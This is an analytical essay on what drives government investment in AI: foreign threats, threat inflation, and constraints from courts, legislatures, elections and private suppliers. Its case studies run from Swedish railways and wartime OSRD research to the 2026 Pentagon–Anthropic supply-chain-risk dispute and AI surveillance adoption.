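A more basic problem is that much of the threat score describes conditions at home. A country with little inequality and few strikes might innovate because its people are well educated and trust each other, yet it would still get a high score for foreign threat. Canada and Switzerland are among Taylor's most innovative countries, and neither has faced military danger like Israel's. He can reply that import dependence is also a threat, but counting more things as threats makes the theory harder to disprove.

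*Innovation and Threats* (2020) uses a cleaner measure of threat, the combined power of foreign states whose foreign policies differ markedly from the country's own. Countries that faced more threat by this measure innovated more, both in general and in military technology. But threatened countries also look for allies, and *Innovation and Alliances*, which Taylor co-wrote, finds that US security ties have a positive effect on innovation, according to Georgia Tech. A country like Taiwan could therefore have advanced because the United States trained its engineers and bought its goods, and less because of its own government's spending. Brummer (2020), in *International Relations and National Innovation*, concludes that threats, alliances and innovation determine one another, which makes it hard to say how much of the innovation is due to the threat.

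All these studies count patents, most of which come from companies. They provide some evidence that foreign threats affect technology, but they don't show whether governments paid for it.

### Two centuries of railways, telephones and tractors

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, study how quickly countries adopt technology that already exists. In their model, a government chooses how strongly to support a new technology, from blocking it to backing it fully. Firms that would lose from it offer the government money or votes to hold back, and consumers offer the same to go ahead. The country may then end up in a dispute with a foreign state, which it is more likely to win if it has adopted the technology. The government ends up choosing the level of support that maximises

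3 × (expected result of foreign disputes) + (firms' benefit) + (consumers' benefit)

The 3 appears because a defeat would hurt the government, the firms and the consumers. Suppose a level of support s, between 0 and 1, is worth s to consumers and costs firms 2s². With no foreign danger, the government chooses 0.25. If each unit of support also reduces each party's expected losses from foreign disputes by 0.2, it chooses 0.4. The danger also weakens the firms' opposition, because support reduces their own expected losses from a war.

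A foreign threat matters most when other states are closely matched. A small improvement then moves a country ahead of many possible opponents, but it would move the country ahead of very few if their strengths differed widely.

To test this, Milner and Solstad followed 20 technologies in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured how concentrated power was among countries each year, using each country's share of the world's population, city-dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel. When concentration was one standard deviation below its average, adoption rose from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. The effect was about a fifth larger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against an enemy. Changes in concentration came before changes in adoption, not the other way round.

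The study has more than 80,000 observations, but every country has the same concentration figure in a given year, so the main comparison is between 188 years. Milner and Solstad repeated the test on those 188 years and still found the effect, though it shrank by about a third once they accounted for the spread of democracy. Increases in military spending by neighbours and great powers, which a finance minister would more readily call a threat, had a much smaller effect.

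Milner and Solstad note that when a few countries are far ahead, others have less interest in paying to catch up. The theory therefore implies that if the United States and China dominate AI, most other governments should be less eager to invest. The contest model predicts the same for countries that are far behind.

Their Swedish case bears more directly on public spending. By 1853, Sweden's parliament had been rejecting proposals to fund railways for more than 25 years. Private attempts had failed, large landowners feared the political effects of industry, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out that October, and parliament met the next month and soon agreed to fund railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later financed the lines as minister of finance, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, railway building took almost 15%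 of government revenue.

People had known for about two decades that trains could move troops, so a new discovery can't explain the change. But the war was more than a thousand miles away, and the Swedes were not initially worried about a direct attack. The war may have frightened parliament into building railways, or it may have given people who already wanted them a better argument. Both could be true, and the speeches alone are not enough to tell.

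### American research in the Second World War

The best-measured case of research spending under threat began in June 1940, the month France surrendered to Germany, when President Roosevelt set up a committee to organise weapons research. The United States entered the war 18 months later. In 1941 the committee became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Until then, the federal government had funded very little research outside agriculture, and many academics distrusted public money.

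Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected the records of all 2,254 contracts issued by the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which were worth more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents. That was more than five times the share before the war or in recent times, and nearly twice the Cold War peak. The contracts contributed to radar, the mass production of penicillin and the early work on the atomic bomb.

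OSRD's purchases were consistent with a real fear of foreign threats. Its first condition for a project was that it would help win the war, so it favoured the atomic bomb over advanced rockets, which it regarded as weapons for a later war. Radar accounted for 6.6% of OSRD's patents, compared with 0.2% of American patents from 1933 to 1940. An agency looking for an excuse to fund its usual contractors would have had little reason to depart so sharply from prewar research.

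To measure the lasting effects, Gross and Sampat compared clusters, each covering one type of technology in one county. Clusters with a larger share of OSRD patents grew no faster than others before 1940, but after the war, doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the main radar laboratory was, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and then fell, but in 1965 they were still more than ten times their pre-war level.

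Later federal funding helped, but Gross and Sampat conclude that the growth didn't depend on it. New firms started up or moved in, and inventors built on each other's work. Some of the growth may have been drawn from other places, since an engineer who moved from Ohio to Massachusetts no longer patented in Ohio. But American patenting in these fields also grew faster than foreign patenting, so the country overall seems to have gained.

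The war changed the government itself less than Tilly's theory might suggest. OSRD closed after the war. Congress argued for five years over who should control research and who should benefit from it, then created the National Science Foundation in 1950 with a small budget. The Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health took over much of the remaining work.

In 2024 a US commission on relations with China urged AI investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Gross and Sampat, in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, caution against generalising too far from the war. One difference is that the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) often funded work that companies weren't pursuing, while American companies now spend far more on AI than the government does. A government that feels threatened today might therefore get more from buying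 or commandeering AI than from funding research. Even so, the Pentagon has requested $46 billion for AI infrastructure, more than four times the value of all OSRD's contracts after adjusting for inflation.

### Sovereign AI in four countries

Wang applies a version of Tilly's argument to AI in the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore. He expects leaders who see a sharper foreign rivalry to do more to strengthen the state. To find out how leaders saw the rivalry, he read speeches and documents since 2017 from each country's highest executive and legislative bodies. He then rated each state on four abilities. The table gives his ratings and the sums he attaches to each country.

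| | United States | France | Brazil | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry in official statements | China as a direct challenger | Dependence on the US and China | Little before 2024 | National survival and regional leadership |
| Funding | Up to $500 billion | Over €10 billion | About $4 billion | About $10 billion (target) |
| Raising money and data | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
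| Directing firms and agencies | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Providing infrastructure and training | Very strong | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Gathering information | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The United States restricted chip exports, set up research institutes and built a network of advisory bodies. France expanded a public supercomputer, funded temporary research institutes and created a body to evaluate AI models. Brazil founded an AI observatory and a centre for algorithmic transparency. Singapore set up a national AI office and put S$70 million into a language model for Southeast Asia.

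The ranking is weaker support for the theory than it looks, even though the country that talks most about a rival has the largest total and the country that talks least has the smallest. The American figure of $500 billion is for Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. Wang counts it because he regards it as state-led, but companies pledged nearly all of the money. The totals also partly reflect the size of each country. Singapore's economy is about a quarter of the size of Brazil's, so its $10 billion is a far bigger commitment relative to its economy than Brazil's $4 billion.

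Wang's measures of cause and effect also overlap. He uses official statements both to judge how leaders see the rivalry and, along with policy documents, as part of his evidence that the state grew stronger. A government that publishes many alarming strategies could therefore score highly on both measures without doing anything more. His third type of evidence, new institutions and programmes, avoids this problem.

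The choice of countries limits the causal claim most. Wang used the method of agreement, which looks for a shared cause among cases with the same outcome, and picked four states that had all expanded their capacity. If 20 of 40 countries saw a serious AI rivalry and 20 didn't, and ten in each group expanded, perceived rivalry would make no difference. But a researcher who studied only the ten expanding countries with a perceived rivalry would find the supposed cause every time. To rule this out, Wang would have needed to include countries that perceived a rivalry but didn't expand, and countries that expanded without perceiving one.

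The differences in degree among Wang's four cases help a little, but the cases also differ in too many other ways. Brazil has no serious regional rival, but Wang also mentions its low research spending and fragmented politics, and any of these could explain its smaller programme. Studies of older technology have made better comparisons. Research cited in *Innovation and Threats* compares Japan, which adopted railways, with China, which did not, and attributes the difference to how each country's leaders connected railways with foreign threats.

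### Other reasons to spend

All four governments Wang studied became more ambitious after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Singapore's 2023 strategy mentions the release in its preface. ChatGPT may have made leaders more afraid of falling behind, but it also showed them that AI was useful, which would have given even a government with no rivals a reason to spend more.

Some of the spending looks like ordinary industrial policy. When the French company Mistral AI wanted a partnership with Nvidia, President Macron contacted Nvidia's leadership himself. France might want a successful AI company for its jobs and tax revenue even if it faced no foreign threats. Wang cites a distinction between commercial competitiveness and military superiority as motives for state support of technology, but the same grant can serve both.

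Governments also copy each other. Colombia and Argentina published AI strategies in 2019, and Brazil followed in 2021 with one that had few means of achieving its aims and that critics called a passive imitation of global trends. Such imitation is more likely to produce a strategy document than a data centre, which is one reason to measure public investment by spending rather than by announced plans.

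Governments can spend more when they seek prestige. Macron presented a €109 billion investment plan as France's answer to Stargate. The United Arab Emirates appointed the world's first AI minister in 2017 and now competes over AI with Saudi Arabia, an ally. The two are competing for regional leadership rather than safety from attack, but their rivalry may still raise spending, as the contest model predicts for any prize that one side wins at the other's expense.

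Companies stand to gain from all these motives. Wang takes his definition of sovereign AI from the blog of Nvidia, which sells the chips that countries need to build it. In submissions to the US government in March 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition that policy would decide. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that companies use such claims to escape regulation, while politicians like them because they are simple. Companies can also use these claims to ask for public money, though the article doesn't examine budgets.

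### Exaggerated threats

In the 1960 American presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy said that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was well ahead. This supposed "missile gap" is the standard example of threat inflation, in which people overstate a foreign danger, deliberately or not, and the government spends more as a result.

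The contest model suggests that an agency that wants a larger budget should describe a close race. Suppose the stake is 100, the cost per unit is 1 and the rival really spends 4. The government's best response is to spend 16. If the agency convinces it that the rival spends 25, the government spends 25, and its true expected payoff falls from 64 to about 61. But if the agency convinces it that the rival spends 81, the government thinks the race is nearly lost and spends only 9.

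Exaggerating the stake has no such limit. If the agency reports the rival's spending honestly but convinces the government that losing would be four times as bad as it really would be, the government spends 36 and its true payoff drops to 54. This may be why so many appeals for AI funding combine a narrow lead with an enormous prize, although people would also make these appeals if the lead really were narrow and the prize enormous.

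Undisputed facts can also support opposite conclusions. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A defence official could cite this as proof that the United States must spend more to stay ahead. The article treats it as proof that a lead won't last, in which case the extra money would buy little.

Officials can exaggerate a threat without being dishonest. The article cites work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon on biases that push leaders towards competitive strategies. An official who sincerely overestimates China will ask for the same budget as a cynical one, but better intelligence could correct the sincere official's mistake and probably wouldn't change the cynic's request.

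### How to tell fear from salesmanship

*Innovation and Threats* measures the danger a country objectively faces, while Wang measures what leaders say about it. Neither study observes what leaders believe about the danger, which is what their decision to invest depends on. *Innovation and Threats* notes that perceived threat still needs research. The most direct evidence would be private records, such as secret intelligence assessments. If these were as alarming as the public speeches, the fear was probably real. However, governments usually keep such records secret for decades.

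Researchers could test whether fear of a rival drives spending by looking at what happens when the rival's programme fails. Spending driven by fear should fall, or at least move to other dangers, whereas spending sustained by contractors and local jobs should continue. The results can be hard to interpret, because a programme may continue for other reasons. The Manhattan Project outlasted the fear of a German bomb, but the war with Japan was still going on and most of the money had already been spent.

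The timing of new spending would also help show whether threats raise it, provided that researchers allow for delays. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) present a diagram of AI competition in which an adversary's threat leads a country to invest in chips, electricity, water and skilled staff. They assume this link rather than test it, but they include the time each input takes to expand. A government threatened this year might order chips within months but wait years for a power station. Comparing this year's threat with this year's total spending could therefore miss a real response.

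Chip export controls may be stronger evidence than the $46 billion request that American leaders take the rivalry with China seriously. AI companies gain from a large public computing programme, so they would lobby for one whether or not China was dangerous. Export controls reduce the sales of powerful American companies, so fear of China explains them better than lobbying by those companies does.

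## How legislatures, courts, elections and private ownership affect investment

A government that fears a rival still needs money, staff and technology from people who can refuse to provide them. Legislators may reject its budget, judges may overturn its orders, voters may remove its leaders, and companies may decline to sell it what it wants. These constraints can reduce public investment in AI, but they can also increase it, because lenders, engineers and citizens are more willing to help a government that has to keep its promises.

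In the basic contest model, a government's best response depends on its rival's spending and on V/c, the ratio of the government's stake to its cost per unit. A constraint can change V, c or both. The table gives three hypothetical cases, and the rival buys 25 units in each.

| | Stake (V) | Cost per unit (c) | Units bought | Chance of winning | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
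| Ruler can leave office safely | 64 | 1 | 15 | 38% | 15 |
| Approval is slow and costly | 100 | 1.25 | 19.7 | 44% | 24.7 |
| Credit is cheap and the public trusts the state | 100 | 0.8 | 30.9 | 55% | 24.7 |

Independent courts lower a leader's stake in keeping power, because a defeated leader need not fear a trial on invented charges. Procurement rules raise the cost of AI capability, since an agency that needs a legal review and several competing bids pays more for each working system. A parliament that controls the budget can lower that cost by reassuring lenders that the state will repay them. Citizens may share medical records more readily if they trust judges to punish misuse.

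Much of this would not show up in budgets. The governments in the last two rows spend almost the same amount, but one gets 57 percent more AI than the other. Against a weaker rival, the government with the higher costs would even have the larger budget.

Most constrained states combine several of these effects. A ruler with a stake of 64 would buy the full 25 units again if trust and cheap credit lowered the cost per unit to 0.64. In the model, constrained states therefore need not invest less overall. But it suggests that they would hold back more on domestic surveillance than on defence, because a pension and a fair trial make losing an election less painful for a ruler but do little to reduce the harm from a foreign defeat.

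### Building a power that opponents will inherit

An elected government that buys AI to select people for tax audits must expect its opponents to run the system one day. The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson study this problem for the state's power to tax in *State Capacity, Conflict and Development* (2009). Their model divides a population into two equal groups, one of which governs. The governing group can pay for tax inspectors and records that will let the state raise more money later, but by then the other group may be in power.

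Suppose the investment lets the state collect an extra pound from everyone. With probability d, the country faces a common danger such as an invasion, and whoever governs spends the money on defence, which is worth a to each person. Otherwise the group in power keeps it all, so each member gets two pounds. If t is the chance that today's government loses power, the extra pound is worth this much to each of its members:

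d × a + (1 − d) × (1 − t) × 2

Each member also pays a pound in tax, so the investment is worthwhile only if the total is above 1. (In the model, the first small investment is almost free.) The table shows the results when a is 3.

| Chance of losing power | No common danger | 30% chance of danger | 60% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.80 | 2.16 | 2.52 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.60 | 2.20 |
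| 90% | 0.20 | 1.04 | 1.88 |

A government that will probably lose power has no reason to strengthen the state if there is no common danger, because its opponents would use the new revenue for themselves. If the danger is serious enough, even a government that is certain to lose power has a reason to invest, because its successor would spend the money on protecting everyone.

In *The Origins of State Capacity*, Besley and Persson find that turnover deters investment less when groups out of power are protected. Suppose the law guarantees those groups 40% of any money the government hands out. With no common danger, a government with a 90% chance of losing power then values the extra pound at 0.84 instead of 0.20. A government with a 10% chance values it at 1.16 instead of 1.80, because it can no longer keep everything. In this example, the protection encourages insecure governments to invest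 and discourages secure ones. Besley and Persson find that inclusive institutions generally raise investment, partly because these institutions make governments spend more on things that benefit everyone.

A 2009 paper reports no known systematic evidence that stable governments build stronger states, but offers England after the revolution of 1688 as a historical example. The revolution strengthened parliament against the crown. One party, the Whigs, then dominated parliament for more than 40 years, and tax income rose to 20 percent of GDP. The case suggests that a constrained government can raise a great deal of money, but England was also fighting expensive wars with France, which would have encouraged investment anyway.

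A longer-run version of the model helps explain why some states never start investing. In *Weak states and steady states*, Besley, Ilzetzki and Persson (2013) find that countries can settle into one of three conditions. Some tax to fund public goods, others tax to pay transfers to favoured groups, and in the weakest, no government builds up the power to tax.

For AI, this reasoning implies that parties alternating in power should agree more easily on missile defence than on software for monitoring political groups. Whoever wins the next election will use missile defence against the same foreign enemies, but may well monitor different groups. The American budget dispute is consistent with this, since the senators who rewrote the 2027 defence request objected mainly to how the administration wanted to pay for the weapons.

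### Peterson's model of AI in public administration

AI makes the state a leader inherits more dangerous because the leader needs fewer people to cooperate in misusing it. To turn a regulator against political opponents, a president would normally have to persuade many officials to apply the rules selectively, and some of them would refuse or talk to journalists. An automated system can process thousands of cases and write a plausible justification for each.

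*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models the risk that a hostile successor will exploit the AI a government brings into its administration. Language models make unpredictable mistakes, so an agency can't defend their decisions in court unless it adds standard tests, approval rules and records. These safeguards make open lawbreaking easier to detect, but they also show insiders exactly what will pass. A successor can draft an order, see whether the system flags it, revise it and try again.

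In a simple version of the model, the chance that an autocratic successor finds a harmful measure that passes review is

1 − e^−(b + h × scale × standardisation)

Here b is the vulnerability that exists without AI, and h measures how easily insiders can exploit the system. Scale and standardisation each run from 0 to 1. If b is 0.05 and h is 1, the autocrat's chance of success is 19% when scale and standardisation are both 0.4, and 50% when both are 0.8.

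Now suppose that expanding from 0.4 to 0.8 would be worth 10 after costs, and that the end of democracy would be a loss of 500. If the next leader has a 5% chance of being an autocrat, the expansion adds 0.05 × 0.31 × 500 = 7.7 in expected harm, so the government should expand. If the chance is 10%, the expected harm is 15.5, so it should not.

Safeguards can reverse that decision. Peterson suggests limiting how many versions of an order a politician can test, separating the officials who review an order from those who carry it out, and giving victims a quick way to appeal. If these measures halved h, the expected harm in the second case would fall to 9.4, and the government would expand after all. Strong courts can therefore increase investment by making it less frightening to hand the result to an opponent. (The calculation leaves out open lawbreaking, which the full model also includes.)

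Peterson finds that standardisation can reduce total risk at first and increase it later. The first rules and records prevent blatant abuse. Later ones prevent less abuse but still make the system easier to learn. In the model, records that help outside overseers always reduce risk, so the danger comes from making approval criteria more uniform and reusable.

The model assumes a government that acts in good faith and cares about what happens after it leaves office. An incumbent who expects to benefit from the abuse won't count it as a drawback. The model is untested, but Peterson proposes testing whether more contested decisions pass review after a change of government in agencies with more automated procedures.

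### Building to bind a successor

Governments may also invest in AI because they expect to lose the next election and want to make their decisions harder for their successors to reverse. For example, a government that is behind in the polls could sign a ten-year contract for a data centre, or write its rules for disability benefits into software that would be expensive to replace.

Peterson's model gives some reason to think this could work. In the model, a burst of pressure to modernise can lead a government to install a large system, and later governments remove only part of it because public services have come to depend on it. Peterson also draws on earlier research in which politicians use administrative procedures to commit the state to a policy. But neither the model nor the earlier research shows that a government has bought AI for this purpose, and the method could backfire because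 a hostile successor can also learn from fixed rules what it can do without consequences.

### Why American agencies are slow to use AI

An agency with permission to buy AI may still struggle to make it work. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) reports that the US federal government was falling behind private companies in adopting AI. Private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the difference was growing. Agencies had too few technical staff, and the paper recommends higher pay and faster security clearances to attract more.

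Procurement causes further delay. An agency may have to authorise a product that another agency has already examined, and the data the product needs may be spread across old computer systems or exist only on paper. Officials also have little reason to try something new, because they risk blame if it fails and seldom benefit from the savings if it succeeds.

These obstacles slowed adoption but did not stop it. Civilian agencies disclosed more than twice as many AI uses in 2024 as in 2023. The Defense Department still dominated federal AI contracts, although it had in the past accounted for less than half of federal spending on information technology. Fear of foreign rivals may partly explain this imbalance, since it gives military officials a reason to try to overcome obstacles that civilian officials accept.

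After buying a system, a government also needs a clear process for acting on its results. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) mentions a field trial of software that looked for fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it identified didn't exist, but the tax department acted on the results slowly and inconsistently because it had no such process.

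Some friction is worthwhile because a review can stop an agency from buying a useless or illegal system. But Vaintrob warns that slow adoption now could lead to reckless adoption in a crisis, when agencies would have less time for testing. A government with few experts also finds it harder to judge the systems companies sell it. Removing reviews would lower c, but worse purchases would partly offset the gain. Hiring engineers would lower c and also improve the government's decisions.

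Data centres face local opposition too. In the United States, cities and counties usually decide what developers can build on private land, so residents who worry about noise, water or electricity bills can fight a project at planning hearings. Even a temporary delay is expensive. If a government buys chips that will be useful for five years and objections delay the building by one year, each remaining year of use costs 25 percent more, which is the same as raising c from 1 to 1.25, as in the first table. Local zoning rules generally don't bind the federal government on its own land, so the Pentagon can avoid some of these disputes by building on military bases. But it will still need power lines and water, which may come from places where residents have a say.

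### When companies own the technology

Private companies own the leading American AI models, and they can refuse particular uses or demand a higher price. A government can respond by tightening its control over these companies, but that may make them less useful. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a state can't maximise both the skill of its private suppliers and its control over them. Its choice depends on how fast the technology is changing and how intense its rivalry with other states is.

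| | Moderate rivalry between states | Strong rivalry between states |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual technological change | Develop the technology together with companies | Build the expertise inside the state |
| Rapid technological change | Rely on voluntary guidelines and flexible contracts | Impose binding rules with penalties |

Rapid change makes a government depend more on companies' knowledge, so it hesitates to interfere. Strong rivalry makes it less willing to let companies decide what its army can use. Under both conditions, the government wants both skill and control, and it turns to rules and penalties because building everything itself would take too long. Johansen and Kruck find that American policy on autonomous weapons has moved through all four approaches over recent decades, ending with binding rules. They expect further changes because each approach leaves the government dissatisfied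 with either the technology or its control over it.

Events since the article came out in October 2025 fit its theory fairly well. In 2026 the Pentagon punished a supplier for limiting what the Pentagon could do, as the theory would predict for a time of rapid change and strong rivalry. However, the Pentagon's plan for government-owned data centres is closer to building capacity inside the state.

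### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion.

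Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. SiliconANGLE's *Even as Anthropic moves deeper into enterprise, it hits a wall* (2026) reported that Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. Anthropic refused on February 26.

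On February 27, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. He wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic, and allowed up to six months for a transition, according to TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute*. Anthropic read the formal letter, which arrived on March 4, as much narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. On March 6, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

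The government had relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under one law was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

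The majority accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions, but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse military tasks. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude once it was in use. But the judges thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

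The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of risk the law describes, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, and it was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

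Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the appeals court's decision doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from using it.

### How courts change the bargaining

The effect of a threatened ban depends on both its scope and its chances in court, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company that dropped its restrictions would lose 30 because customers and staff would trust it less, and would gain 10 from the government contract. The company refuses, because accepting would leave it 20 worse off. If the government threatens a ban that would cost it another 40, the company gives in. But if the company thinks a court has a 60% chance of overturning the ban, the expected penalty is only 16, which is less than 20, so it still refuses.

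A company has less reason to give in if it doubts that the ban will survive, or if the ban is narrowed so that it would lose only its defence customers rather than every customer that sells anything to the military. Anthropic had already refused when Hegseth announced the broader version, so it was evidently prepared to risk a large penalty.

If the Washington ruling survives, the next company will take such a threat more seriously. If the company in the example had only a 20% chance of winning in court, its expected penalty would be 32, and it would give in. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the decision could let the government use a law usually aimed at hostile or compromised suppliers against domestic ones whose terms conflict with its needs.

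But the ban did not give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude. In February, SiliconANGLE described Claude as the only major chatbot approved for classified work, so the ban initially left the government worse off. *The battle for AI sovereignty* (2026), a commentary from ECAEF, a free-market foundation in Liechtenstein, cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces used Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification in strikes on Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's announcement.

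Competition soon reduced the damage when OpenAI signed an agreement that accepted use for any "lawful purpose". Private ownership constrains a government much less when several companies offer similar products and at least one will accept its terms. If only one company had offered a suitable model, the same ban would have hurt the Pentagon far more.

ECAEF argues that governments are "capturing" companies whose technology matters to national security, and that the attempt alone has shown the industry the consequences of resisting. The threat has probably made some suppliers more cautious, but companies that fear a ban may also ask for more money, keep their best engineers on commercial work or avoid defence contracts altogether. Johansen and Kruck's trade-off implies that the Pentagon will lose some private expertise as it gains control, though the rulings are too recent for anyone to have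 measured the loss.

Companies can also seek help from voters and legislators. ECAEF reported in May 2026 that political groups backed by major AI companies had raised more than $125 million to influence that year's congressional elections, while groups favouring regulation funded opposing candidates. In a Gallup poll, 80 percent of Americans wanted safety rules for AI even if the rules slowed development. A president who depends on Congress for the defence budget has to consider how legislators will react to a dispute with an AI supplier.

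### Contracts, shares and loans

Governments that want to avoid disputes with their suppliers can try to write contracts that make governments less dependent on them. On November 27, 2026, Poland agreed to pay about $300 million over five years for Maven, battlefield analysis software from the American company Palantir. According to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, the defence minister said that all servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces and that no European company could offer the same capabilities. In June, France decided to replace Palantir in its internal intelligence service with a domestic supplier.

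Keeping the servers protects Poland's data from being moved or cut off from abroad, but it doesn't let Poland write or update the software. The newsletter raises the question of what will happen to the army's targeting work if the contract ends after five years.

Governments can also respond by taking a stake in a supplier. Chen sees the Trump administration's equity stakes as part of an industrial policy that also props up fossil fuel, property and asset management businesses, and expects this policy to harm workers, communities and the environment. On this account, American companies have gained the government's backing while it also demands more of them as a customer.

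An equity stake in a supplier makes AI only slightly cheaper for the government. Suppose the supplier keeps 30 percent of its sales as profit and the government owns a tenth of the company. The government gets back 3 percent of what it pays, which lowers c from 1 to 0.97 and raises its best response from 25 units to 25.8. The actual benefit is smaller, because the government has to pay for the shares first. Its main reason for buying them must be influence over the company, or a better chance that the company will still serve the government in a crisis.

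Ownership also gives the government conflicting interests. Fining or banning the company would lower the value of the government's own shares, and rivals bidding for the same contract might reasonably doubt that they would be treated fairly. The government could end up with a more reliable supplier but less of the competition that gave the Pentagon an alternative to Anthropic.

A government can support a supplier with a loan without becoming an owner. Banner and Backbone cites a ProPublica report that the Pentagon was considering a loan of up to $15 billion to Hadrian Automation, almost twice what the company is worth. The loan would fund a dozen automated factories for munitions, drones and other equipment. Hadrian's investors include Donald Trump Jr.'s venture firm. Whatever the merits of this loan, such loans can help an incumbent's allies as well as the army, which gives the incumbent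 a reason to invest that is unrelated to a foreign rival. Legislatures and courts may prevent waste by demanding to know who benefits.

### The narrow corridor

Acemoglu and Robinson, whose earlier model explained why rulers block technology, argued in a 2019 book that liberty depends on a balance between the state and society, which they call the "narrow corridor". They call a state too strong for its citizens to control a "despotic Leviathan" and one too weak to keep order an "absent Leviathan". A country stays in the corridor only if the state and society gain power together.

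Bullock and colleagues apply this idea to artificial general intelligence. They worry that a government with it could watch and control its citizens far more closely than any government has before. But they also think AI could spread to companies and other groups faster than governments adopt it, leaving the state unable to govern them. A country could therefore leave the corridor because its government invested too much in AI or too little.

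Bullock and colleagues trace these dangers through three levels of government. AI could take over many of the small decisions that officials now make using their own judgement. Agencies might then reorganise around the software, leaving fewer people in a position to object. Elections and public consultation could also change, for better or worse, if AI altered how citizens tell governments what they want. They recommend keeping meaningful human oversight, adopting technologies that protect privacy and finding new ways for citizens to take part in decisions.

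The corridor argument is a forecast, and no one has measured the corridor's edges, so a finance minister couldn't use it to calculate a safe AI budget. Peterson's model is more specific about one part of the argument. In the model, if a government doubles both the scale and the standardisation of its AI, the added vulnerability quadruples, so safeguards would have to make the system four times harder for insiders to exploit to keep the risk unchanged.

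Under that rule, a legislature that approves a large AI programme should also fund the auditors, judges and technical staff who will check it. This makes the programme more expensive, but it also makes the opposition more willing to vote for it. The opposition might run the programme after the next election, but would want protection from it if it lost the one after.

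## How autocracies and constrained states differ in practice

Comparisons across countries suggest that autocracies and weak democracies buy a lot of surveillance AI relative to the little other advanced technology they import, but don't show that autocracies buy more of it overall than constrained states do. Researchers have compared more countries on surveillance than on any other kind of public AI. It is also the usual evidence for the argument that autocracies invest more in AI because legislatures, courts and voters make it harder for constrained states to buy.

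### Counting the countries that use surveillance AI

In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Feldstein (2019) searched news reports, company documents and other public sources for signs of AI surveillance in 176 countries. He found facial recognition, policing software that predicts crime, or "safe city" systems that link large numbers of cameras and sensors in 75 of them. The rate was 51 percent among liberal democracies, 41 percent among both weaker democracies and autocracies that hold flawed elections, and 37 percent among closed autocracies, which don't hold multiparty elections for their leaders.

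Military spending was a much better predictor of AI surveillance use than regime type was. Of the 50 countries with the largest military budgets, 40 (80 percent) used AI surveillance, compared with 35 (28 percent) of the other 126. But the countries with the largest military budgets are mostly large or rich, and can afford more of everything. Fewer than a quarter of countries in sub-Saharan Africa used AI surveillance, and Feldstein thinks the main reason was a lack of basic technology such as broadband.

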